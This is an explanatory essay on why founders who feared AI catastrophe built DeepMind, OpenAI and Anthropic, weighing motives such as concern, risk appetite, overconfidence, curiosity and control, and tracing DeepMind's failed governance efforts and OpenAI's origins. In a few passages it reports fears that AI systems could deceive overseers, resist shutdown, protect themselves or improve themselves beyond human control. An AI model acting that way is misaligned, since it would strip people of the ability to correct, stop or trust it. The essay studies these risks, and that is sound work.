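# Why people worried about AI catastrophe founded the leading AI laboratories

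## The pattern and the explanations offered for it

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the companies that train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010; Google later bought it and now runs it as Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Each founding group included people who thought advanced AI might kill or disempower humanity. People disagree about why they built it anyway, and the answer affects how far anyone should trust their judgement now.

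Some founders voiced the fear early. Shortly before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a 2011 interview, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Both remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence.

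On 30 May 2023 the heads of all three laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, and the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Earlier that month, students picketed a talk by Altman in London. Kahn (2023) reports in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that the students thought it was crazy for a man who had warned of "lights out for all of us" to keep building more advanced AI.

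By September 2026 the same question had reached a mass audience. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Two weeks later Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing a technology that could outpace human control (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026). Both men were still competing to make their models more powerful, though Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* described them as afraid of that race.

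### What the founders feared

A frontier AI laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Training means adjusting a very large network of numbers until it performs well on huge amounts of data and practice tasks. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell just by reading the code what the system will do in a new situation. According to Salon (2024), DeepMind's founders explicitly set out to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can.

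In a passage quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Sutskever says that the beliefs and desires of the first AGIs will matter a great deal. If developers fail to set them correctly, he warns, something like natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. Such a system could endanger people without hating them, simply by being too powerful. Axios lists other routes to disaster: people using AI to design biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than humans can follow.

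"AI catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control, and harm on a comparable scale. People who give odds often mean different outcomes among these, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of about 20% from Musk and 10–25% from Amodei, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who also runs an AI company, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

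### Whether they meant it

Some critics say the fear was never real. Kahn described AI experts who in 2023 saw the talk of extinction as a ploy to hype the products and distract regulators from harms already under way. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds mostly by pointing to the chronology. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he had any job in the technology industry. Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, recalled a time when nobody there, at any level, had permission to discuss human extinction with outsiders. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, remarks that companies do not usually ban their most effective marketing message.

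The dates seem to rule out the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell products, but they leave open a weaker suspicion. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that around 2015 a talented executive could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue, because some funders believed it more deeply than the executive did. On this view, the founders accepted the argument in the abstract without ever picturing their own families dead. This is a guess about other people's minds by writers who want the laboratories to stop, though they had talked with many of the founders beforehand. The founders' statements cannot settle the question, but their actions when acting on the belief required sacrifices are better evidence.

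### Five explanations

The founders themselves give the concern explanation, saying they entered because they expected this to lower the chance of catastrophe. Entry here means founding an organisation that builds the technology, as opposed to studying, criticising or regulating it. Their account depends on the replaceability premise, the claim that if we do not build it, someone else will, about as soon and less carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thought the risk depended on who built the technology and how, so a careful company could make the world safer than it would otherwise be. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that staying out would forgo AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei wrote both essays five years after Anthropic's founding,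 as chief executive of a company preparing to sell shares to the public, so they are good evidence of the argument but weaker evidence of the founders' motives in 2021.

The risk-appetite explanation is that founders entered because they tolerate danger more than other people do, or want money, power or fame more. Its proponents like to cite a remark Altman made before OpenAI existed, which Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. Altman said he thought AI would probably destroy the world, and that some "great companies" would come first. *If Anyone Builds It* compares Amodei's 10–25% estimate with the standard of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The rewards are also real, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to Anthropic's planned share sale and its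 boast of a $30 trillion potential market.

Some experimental evidence suggests that temperament should not be given much weight. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe moves gave a larger immediate payoff and advanced a player faster, but raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. Players' positions in the race explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their individual attitudes to risk did. However, the players were already in the race, and the setback affected only the player who had made the unsafe moves. The experiment is evidence about how competitors behave once they have entered a race, but it does not show who chooses to enter.

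Selected overconfidence means that the people who enter the field tend to be those who most overestimate their own care, because that estimate led them to enter. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some people in 2015 thought aligning a superintelligence (getting it to want what its makers intend) might be hard in the way rocket launches are hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI. The effect doesn't require founders to be more reckless than average. If many people consider founding a laboratory and each misjudges their own care a little, those who go ahead will disproportionately be people who overestimated it. After entry, a separate mechanism can take over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions confirmation bias and the desire to frame one's decisions as "the right thing to do". Selected overconfidence is hard to test because, for years, a founder who really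 is more careful than everyone else sounds exactly like one who wrongly believes it.

Two other motives come up often: scientific curiosity, or the wish to see advanced AI exist, and the wish for control. Herbst argues that the laboratories race because their leaders fear each other, with each chief executive believing that he is the one who can be trusted with AI. In 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk about OpenAI's path less than a week before Musk asked a gathering of US governors to regulate AI. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of the email's bullet points: "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." The wish for control overlaps with concern about catastrophe when a founder wants control only so that nobody worse has it. Such a founder would give up control to a trustworthy alternative, unlike one who wants it for its own sake.

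All five explanations can be true of one person. Remarks Musk made in June 2025, after he had started an AI company, combined concern, replaceability, optimism, curiosity and a high tolerance for danger. He said he had been dragging his feet for fear of making the Terminator films real, until he realised it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good for humanity. He had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

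### When entry lowers the risk

The concern explanation rests on a claim about probabilities, and simple arithmetic shows what has to hold for it to be right. Take a would-be founder who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. If they stay out, somebody else builds the decisive system, the one that settles how the arrival of AGI goes, and the chance of catastrophe is r_o (o for others). If they enter, there is a chance q that their own laboratory builds it, and then the chance of catastrophe is r_s (s for self). Entry also draws money, talent and rivalry into the field, which speeds everyone up and adds a risk a. The total with entry is q·r_s + (1 − q)·r_o + a, against r_o without it, so entry lowers the risk only if

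q(r_o − r_s) > a

If q is 25%, r_o is 20%, r_s is 10% and a is 1 percentage point, the founder's entry removes a quarter of the 10-point gap between r_o and r_s, or 2.5 points, and acceleration adds back 1 point. The risk falls from 20% to 18.5%. If r_s is really 18%, entry removes only 0.5 points before acceleration adds 1, and the risk rises to 20.5%. The break-even value of r_s is 16%. A founder can therefore be right that their own laboratory is safer than the others and still increase the risk, because it may not be safer by enough to offset the effect of speeding up the field. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

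The 20% figure for r_o assumes the replaceability premise, that somebody else would certainly build the system. If the chance of that were only 50%, the risk without the founder's entry would be 10%, and the founder with r_s at 10% would raise it to 11% by entering.

A laboratory's influence on its rivals would add another term to this calculation, and much of Anthropic's stated case rests on that influence. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the idea that rivals copy a responsible company's published safety techniques and practices, partly because recruits and customers ask for them. Suppose a laboratory's example cuts its rivals' risk by 2 points. Since there is a 75% chance that one of those rivals builds the decisive system, the example lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points, which turns the 0.5-point loss above into a 1-point gain. But a laboratory's influence can also raise the risk. If developers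 cut corners when they fall behind, as the players in the race experiment did, a strong new competitor makes its rivals less careful.

Greater fear of a technology can strengthen the case for building it, if a founder believes their own care would reduce the danger. Suppose they believe it would halve the danger, whatever its size, and keep q and a as before. If they put r_o at 4%, entry raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points on balance, and they should stay out. If they put r_o at 20%, entry lowers the risk by 1.5 points, and at 40% it lowers it by 4. Someone who claims no special care, with r_s equal to r_o, should stay out however frightened they are.

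Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result in a model of two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The winner takes a prize V and pays a cost I, and a catastrophe costs both players D. If a player thinks both sides equally safe, D drops out of the decision, because the same disaster threatens whoever goes first. If the player thinks their own chance of a safe outcome, π_self, is better than the rival's, π_rival, the advantage of going first becomes

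π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term, which grows with D, the "saviour premium". Suppose going first costs 10, and a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 90% and its rival's at 80%. If the player ignores catastrophe, it needs a prize of about 11 to make going first worthwhile. With D at 50 it needs less than 6, and with D at 100 it would go first for no prize. The model deals with when to deploy in a winner-takes-all race that has already begun. It doesn't cover the decision to found a company. Tan offers Amodei, Musk and Altman as real cases, but Amodei disputes that reading of his strategy. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

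Both formulas depend on the gap in safety that the founder perceives, so a mistaken perception motivates as strongly as an accurate one. Concern and overconfidence therefore multiply each other, because fear makes the stakes large and trust in one's own care turns large stakes into a reason to build. This also helps explain a remark made in September 2026 by Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models at Anthropic. He says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that the more senior an employee at an AI developer is, the more concerned they generally are. If fear simply kept people away from this work, we would expect the opposite, although one insider's impression is weak evidence.

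### What each explanation predicts

Founders with different motives can say the same things, so the useful evidence is how they act when those motives would lead to different choices. Three such situations recur: a safeguard fails, a feared rival becomes less of a threat, or someone proposes a joint slowdown.

| Explanation | A safeguard fails | The feared rival fades | A joint slowdown is on offer |
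|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | The founder raises their estimate of their own risk, and pauses or gives up revenue | The main reason for haste has gone, so the founder slows down or leaves | The founder accepts, even at a cost to their lead, and wants outsiders to check compliance |
| Risk appetite | The founder fixes what customers or regulators would punish and keeps to the schedule | The founder presses the advantage | The founder accepts only terms that protect profit or position |
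| Selected overconfidence | The founder sees a one-off, now mended, and barely changes the estimate | The founder sincerely finds another rival to distrust | The founder backs limits but thinks their own laboratory needs them least |
| Scientific curiosity | The founder studies the failure and carries on | Little changes | The founder minds limits on research more than limits on release |
| Wish for control | The founder keeps the decision about what happens next in-house | The founder consolidates the lead | The founder accepts if they help to write the rules |

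The rows overlap in practice. A founder moved by concern may be right to carry on after a failure if their own risk is still below break-even, or if the failure shows that rivals are no safer. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The concern explanation predicts such a commitment, but the commitment depends on the founders' own belief, which is unreliable if they were selected for overconfidence.

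*If Anyone Builds It* observes that engineers now justify the race by pointing to China, which is not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. This change needs similar care in interpretation, because the new rival may be real. It counts more against the founders if the old rival had faded and they went looking for a replacement.

Slowdowns best distinguish between the explanations when a company has to give something up. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow the pace of AI development, and that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Every explanation in the table is consistent with a founder welcoming a slowdown on those terms. A company that stopped alone while it was ahead, or agreed to stay behind, would be much harder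 to explain by appetite for risk.

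## DeepMind and the hope of one careful project

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, its co-founder Shane Legg answered a researcher's emailed questions about the dangers of AI. The company had no product to promote, so his answers are unusually good evidence of what a founder believed. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at 5% to 50%, but said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

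Someone with those beliefs could have campaigned against AI research or worked on safety theory, and the rest of the interview suggests why Legg did neither. The interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly say how to make one safe. He thought some theory was worth doing, but that abstract analysis would be very shaky without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI." He also saw dangers in public alarm. Too few people knew about the risk, but by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

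He also doubted that the first human-level machine would make itself superhuman on its own. He thought it more likely that the people who understood how it worked would scale it up before it began improving itself. If he was right, it matters a great deal who those people are.

Together, these answers amount to a reason to build AGI. The danger is large and may be less than twenty years away, safety research needs something real to study, and the first team to succeed will make the decisions that matter. Sounding the alarm might only attract less careful teams. One reader objected at the time that researchers could work on understanding AGI without trying to build it, by mapping a space of designs and checking that it was safe before exploring it. The argument also doesn't show that Legg's own team would be the careful one, and this gap matters more for the question of motive. He seems to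 have taken his team's care for granted, and selected overconfidence would enter through that assumption.

Legg held much of this view before he founded the company, although he gave the interview afterwards and might have been justifying his choice. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises a talk that Legg gave in London on 31 October 2009. On his last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a million billion calculations a second), and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. There would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", a way of designing AI so that it stays safe for people however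 intelligent it becomes.

Legg stated most of the replaceability premise here, the year before DeepMind was founded. He expected the field to be crowded whatever he did, and to be unprepared. He was right about the crowding, though DeepMind contributed to it.

In a 2009 blog post, Legg proposed something like a venture-capital firm for AGI, which would back several teams, drop those that stalled and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. He thought that relying on a single, centrally coordinated effort to produce a provably correct design would almost certainly fail, though the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked seemed to him to consider this the only route to safe AGI. Legg's plan relies on the parent organisation recognising when to shift its focus to safety and being willing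 to do so despite pressure from investors and rivals.

Legg still put capability first many years later. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked him what it would take to align superhuman AI. Legg replied that trying to contain a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy. He said developers should build one that understands the world, people and ethics deeply, and that reasons step by step about which action is most ethical. Such a system has to be very capable before it can be safe in Legg's sense. Patel objected that people mostly worry about an AI that understands the effects of its actions but cares about the wrong ones. Legg agreed that developers would also have to convey the right values to it.

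### One team, and the money to start it

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had turned to neuroscience, bonded with Legg over a 2009 lecture about the danger of AI. When they started DeepMind the next year, they looked for money among people who already took superhuman AI seriously. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference funded by the billionaire investor Peter Thiel. He spoke about how the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, but he was really there to get a minute with Thiel.

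Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) describes a party at Thiel's home where Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, two chess pieces with the same value but very different strengths. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about AI risk, invested later. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

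*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind written with close access to its subject, gives the fullest account of what Hassabis hoped to do with the money. Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, but he shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single project developed it. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre, where they would concentrate on building a safe superintelligence. The idea drew partly on Los Alamos and partly on the novel *Ender's Game*, and Hassabis identified strongly with the novel's hero, a gifted boy who trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens.

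The case for entering is far stronger if there will be a single project than if there will be a crowded race. The previous section's illustrative figures put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if others build the decisive system and 10% if the founder does. If the founder's team has a 90% chance of being the one that builds it, and its existence doesn't speed anybody else up, the overall risk falls from 20% to 11%. In the earlier example of a crowded race, the risk fell only to 18.5%, even though the founder was just as careful. A founder who expects the first situation and ends up in the second has misjudged what other people would do, and being careful inside the laboratory can't correct that mistake.

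The plan relied on the large assumption that other people would cooperate. The best researchers would have to join one team, and the people rich enough to fund a second team would have to decide not to. They would all need to believe that Hassabis was the right person to be in charge. Legg's 2009 plan required less cooperation because it allowed for several teams, but it also had one organisation overseeing them all.

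### The scientist's motive

Fear of catastrophe was never Hassabis's only reason, and it may not have been the main one. Mallaby portrays him as valuing knowledge for its own sake and wanting to surpass Newton and Einstein. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, he says he has always been fascinated by what a classical computer can and can't model, and by what the answer would reveal about the nature of reality. An interviewer at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described DeepMind's ambition to him as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Hassabis replied that the broad arc had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

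His choices as head of the company support this. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Legg told Patel that projects like AlphaFold were "not really feeding into AGI". DeepMind took them on because they were chances to do something significant. A founder interested only in reaching AGI before a careless rival would have assigned those researchers to other work. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Hassabis made a Nobel Prize a business objective, according to three people familiar with the effort. Cai also reports that insiders said he resisted projects that might have brought in revenue or a better position in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

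So money explains little about Hassabis, though he has gained some fame by winning a Nobel Prize. Curiosity explains more, and it is more compatible with concern about AGI than it first appears. Somebody who both wants AGI to exist and fears it has two reasons to prefer that scientists build it slowly, in one place. The two motives conflict only when safety would require giving up the science. Hassabis didn't face that choice under his early plan, because its safest course was also the one he would most enjoy.

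### The sale to Google and Musk's rival bid

By 2013 DeepMind was short of money. Thiel had backed it partly because it was a contrarian bet. Mallaby writes that Thiel had stopped by late 2012 because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising, which took time from research. In 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google for around $650 million.

The founders sold DeepMind on the condition that a board would oversee the ethics and safety of its work and that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. They had also turned down a higher offer from Facebook, because Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Refusing the higher offer is evidence that they weren't motivated by greed, but it doesn't show whether they were motivated by concern about AI's dangers or by scientific curiosity, since a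 scientist who wanted a committed patron would have refused it too.

Elon Musk, who had put money into DeepMind, also tried to buy it in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. He had boasted of his investment to Larry Page, who ran Google, and this may have helped bring about the sale Musk was trying to prevent. Accounts differ on which buyer offered DeepMind more autonomy. Computing power seems to have decided the matter, since Google could credibly promise it and Musk might have struggled to pay for it without Thiel's backing.

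Mallaby thinks Musk was hurt and possessive, and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself. Musk took to calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had worked on. Mallaby's reading is harsh, and his book may be unfair to Hassabis's enemies because it relied so heavily on Hassabis's cooperation. Musk would also have been upset if he sincerely thought Google would be careless with AI. But at least one of the two men must have been wrong, since each thought AI would be safest under his own influence.

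Hassabis's decision to sell is harder to explain as a simple wish for control, because he gave up legal control of his company. He kept charge of the research and gained Google's computing power, but he accepted promises that only Google could enforce. The project's safety now depended on Google's goodwill as well as his own care.

### The safety board meets at SpaceX

The oversight board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and both heard its plans. Within months both were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had invited them in good faith, and they used what they had heard to "double-cross" him. People who believed in the single project saw OpenAI's founding as the point where things went wrong.

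The board would have been flawed even if everyone had acted in good faith. Outsiders can oversee a laboratory only if they know what it is doing, and in 2015 the outsiders who understood AI, cared about its dangers and had the standing to challenge Google were also capable of starting a competitor. A member who grew more afraid because of what he heard had more reason to start one. Legg had warned in 2011 that worry about AI might set off an arms race, but he had pictured companies and governments panicking in secret, whereas here the worry spread through a safety meeting that DeepMind had called.

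The meeting also exposed the weak point in the founders' reasoning. They had expected other people who feared AI to see DeepMind as the careful project and support it, but Musk saw it as a careless corporation with a head start. If fear of catastrophe leads each worried person to trust only himself, the fear that drew the founders to a single project also defeats that project, because it leads others to start their own laboratories.

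### Project Mario

With the board discredited, DeepMind's leaders tried to win a stronger legal position within Google or, failing that, outside it. Suleyman had been the most eager of them to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Mallaby tells the story of the new effort, called Project Mario.

Its main part was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats for DeepMind, three for its parent company and three for independent members. The independents would in effect have settled any dispute between DeepMind and Google, since either side would have needed at least two of their votes to reach a majority of five. Google would have been paying for a laboratory whose board could overrule it.

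Hassabis and his colleagues proposed to give the deciding votes to outsiders, as the concern explanation predicts. A founder who wanted power for its own sake would have sought a majority for himself, or kept quiet and relied on being indispensable. Hassabis and his colleagues would still have gained from the plan, because it would have given DeepMind three votes, and a wholly owned subsidiary has none against its parent.

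Google had little reason to agree unless it stood to lose something by refusing, so DeepMind's leaders also prepared to leave. Their plan called for $5 billion, more than seven times what Google had paid for the company. Hoffman, one of the two guests whose conduct after the SpaceX meeting had so angered Hassabis, pledged $1 billion of it. His pledge suggests that at least one of the people who had helped split the field was willing to fund an independent DeepMind.

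The project collapsed. DeepMind stayed inside Google without the board or its independence, and Hassabis stayed with it. Resigning would have been the clearest evidence of concern that any founder had yet given, but staying isn't clear evidence that he lacked it. Google owned DeepMind, so those who left would have had to start again with whatever staff and money they could gather, while Google kept the existing systems and hired replacements. If Hassabis believed he made the laboratory safer, he had reason to think that leaving would make Google's AI more dangerous and add another competitor to the race. But the same argument applies after any defeat, so a founder who accepts it would never have to leave over a broken safeguard.

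### From structures to personal influence

"Safety isn't about governance structures," Hassabis later told Mallaby. He had concluded from the failure that safety depended on having influence where people made the decisions, and he intended to use his own.

This was partly reasonable, because formal boards had failed him twice, and a board does little good if the company that pays for everything can ignore it. But he changed his mind about structures only after he had failed to get one. An independent board can also stop a founder who has misjudged the danger, whereas personal influence makes the outcome depend more on the founder's judgement. If Hassabis belongs among those who most overrate their own care, he had swapped a check on that error for something that magnifies it. Selected overconfidence fits this step better than it fits anything he did earlier.

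For a while his influence did grow. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 surprised Google, and in 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis told Mallaby that spring, "This is wartime". He now ran one of the largest AI efforts in the world because Google needed to catch up. He could press for caution as long as the laboratory kept pace, but any caution that made it fall behind would weaken his position to ask for more.

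The promise about weapons fared no better than the board. In 2018, after an employee backlash against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google made a broader pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed that language in February 2025, and that in April 2026 it signed a deal letting the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so it is hard to see what remains of the condition the founders set in 2014.

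More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Some of the London staff began a union drive, and Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for over two years, resigned. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft signed contracts similar to Google's. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products.

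Hassabis signed the post announcing the 2025 change, alongside James Manyika, a senior Google executive, so Google had not simply overridden him. They argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may well have come to believe this, as the world had changed a good deal since 2014. Still, he was helping to justify removing a safeguard he had asked for, and fear of a rival was again a reason.

### August 2026

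On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. He also became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily work as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai.

Google presented the change as a way to give Hassabis more influence. In their memos to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) described a role that would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close, that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity, and that he wanted time to think about the big picture. He would keep advising Kavukcuoglu and working with Pichai on strategy. Pichai told staff that Google had to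 "accelerate all this work". Neither man used the word "safety" or mentioned any power for the new chairman to delay or stop a model.

Reporters found other pressures. Cai notes that Google had planned to release its flagship Gemini model in June and still hadn't done so. A source told him that leaders of Google's cloud business cheered Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for commercial work. An Alphabet spokesperson said that Hassabis would have few direct reports. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) put the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and quoted Kavukcuoglu telling staff that they must operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

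Accounts disagree about whether Hassabis chose to step down as chief executive. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, from two people familiar with his thinking, that nobody forced him out. They said he had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he found little satisfaction as a technology executive and preferred to be a scientist. DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts may be biased, since one comes from friends of Hassabis and the other from anonymous staff at an unhappy laboratory.

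Both versions undermine the idea that his personal influence was the safeguard. If Albergotti's sources are right, Hassabis let go of the system most likely to become AGI, at a time when he thought AGI was near, partly because running it bored him. That would fit the curiosity explanation far better than the wish for control. It would also suggest that his concern about AI came second to his curiosity, although Albergotti counts preventing accidental catastrophe among Hassabis's passions. If the engineers are right, Google could reduce his influence whenever it liked, which is the weakness Project Mario had been meant to fix.

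A more charitable reading is that Hassabis thinks the important decisions about AGI will soon be political, and that he can do more by talking to governments than by managing product releases. In his memo, he wrote only of wanting to help influence what is to come and of working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Even on that reading, he gave up a chief executive's power to refuse to release a model, and as a chairman with few direct reports he has to persuade somebody else to refuse. One Google executive told Albergotti that people inside the company expected the change to speed up AI development.

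In September Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and gives founders Hassabis and Legg a new platform for persuasion. The two are directors, along with Manyika. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) notes the institute's disclaimer that the essays are not Google's official view. When it launched, Legg said that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and he called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering". The month before, Kavukcuoglu, who oversees Gemini's development, had promised speed.

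## OpenAI and the fear of Google

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post on why people should fear superhuman machine intelligence. He explained that such a machine could kill everyone without being hostile, because it might be pursuing some unrelated goal and need resources that people were using. He compared this to the way people wash bacteria off their hands because they don't want them in the way, not out of ill will. Survival helps with most goals, so a machine might also come to protect itself even if nobody had programmed it to. Altman was scathing about people who accepted all this but assumed that such a machine would never be built or was certainly a long way off.

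Altman's remedy was regulation, and he didn't propose to build anything himself. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* also includes his second post, in which he asked governments to watch for groups close to success and to make companies show regulators what their systems could do. Past some checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, with a person approving each round of self-improvement. Altman thought American companies had a big enough lead to bear a little regulation, though some people feared that such rules would let another country get there first. He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

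On May 25, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned what a successful start-up pays. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

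Those few lines contain the replaceability premise and most of an argument for entry, but they give no reason to think that Google would be careless or that Altman's project would be more careful. His view of the leaders had also changed. In the blog posts, he had treated the American lead as a reason not to worry about regulation. Google must have accounted for much of that lead, but he now saw Google as the problem.

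In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The project would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide hard cases about how to use the technology. Altman also had a letter on regulation, but he thought he should wait to release it until the laboratory had got going. Perhaps he expected people to listen more to someone who had a laboratory. Even so, he had recently called for regulation and was now putting building first. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

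Musk sent that reply on 24 June 2015, before DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX in August. What he heard at the meeting may have made him more determined to start a rival laboratory, but it can't have given him the idea.

### Musk and Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's Larry Page. In his account, reported in Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

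This conversation was private, and the account of it is Musk's alone. He gave it under oath, but a decade later and in a lawsuit where it helped his case. The friendship also seems to have ended for a more ordinary reason, which is that Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after that.

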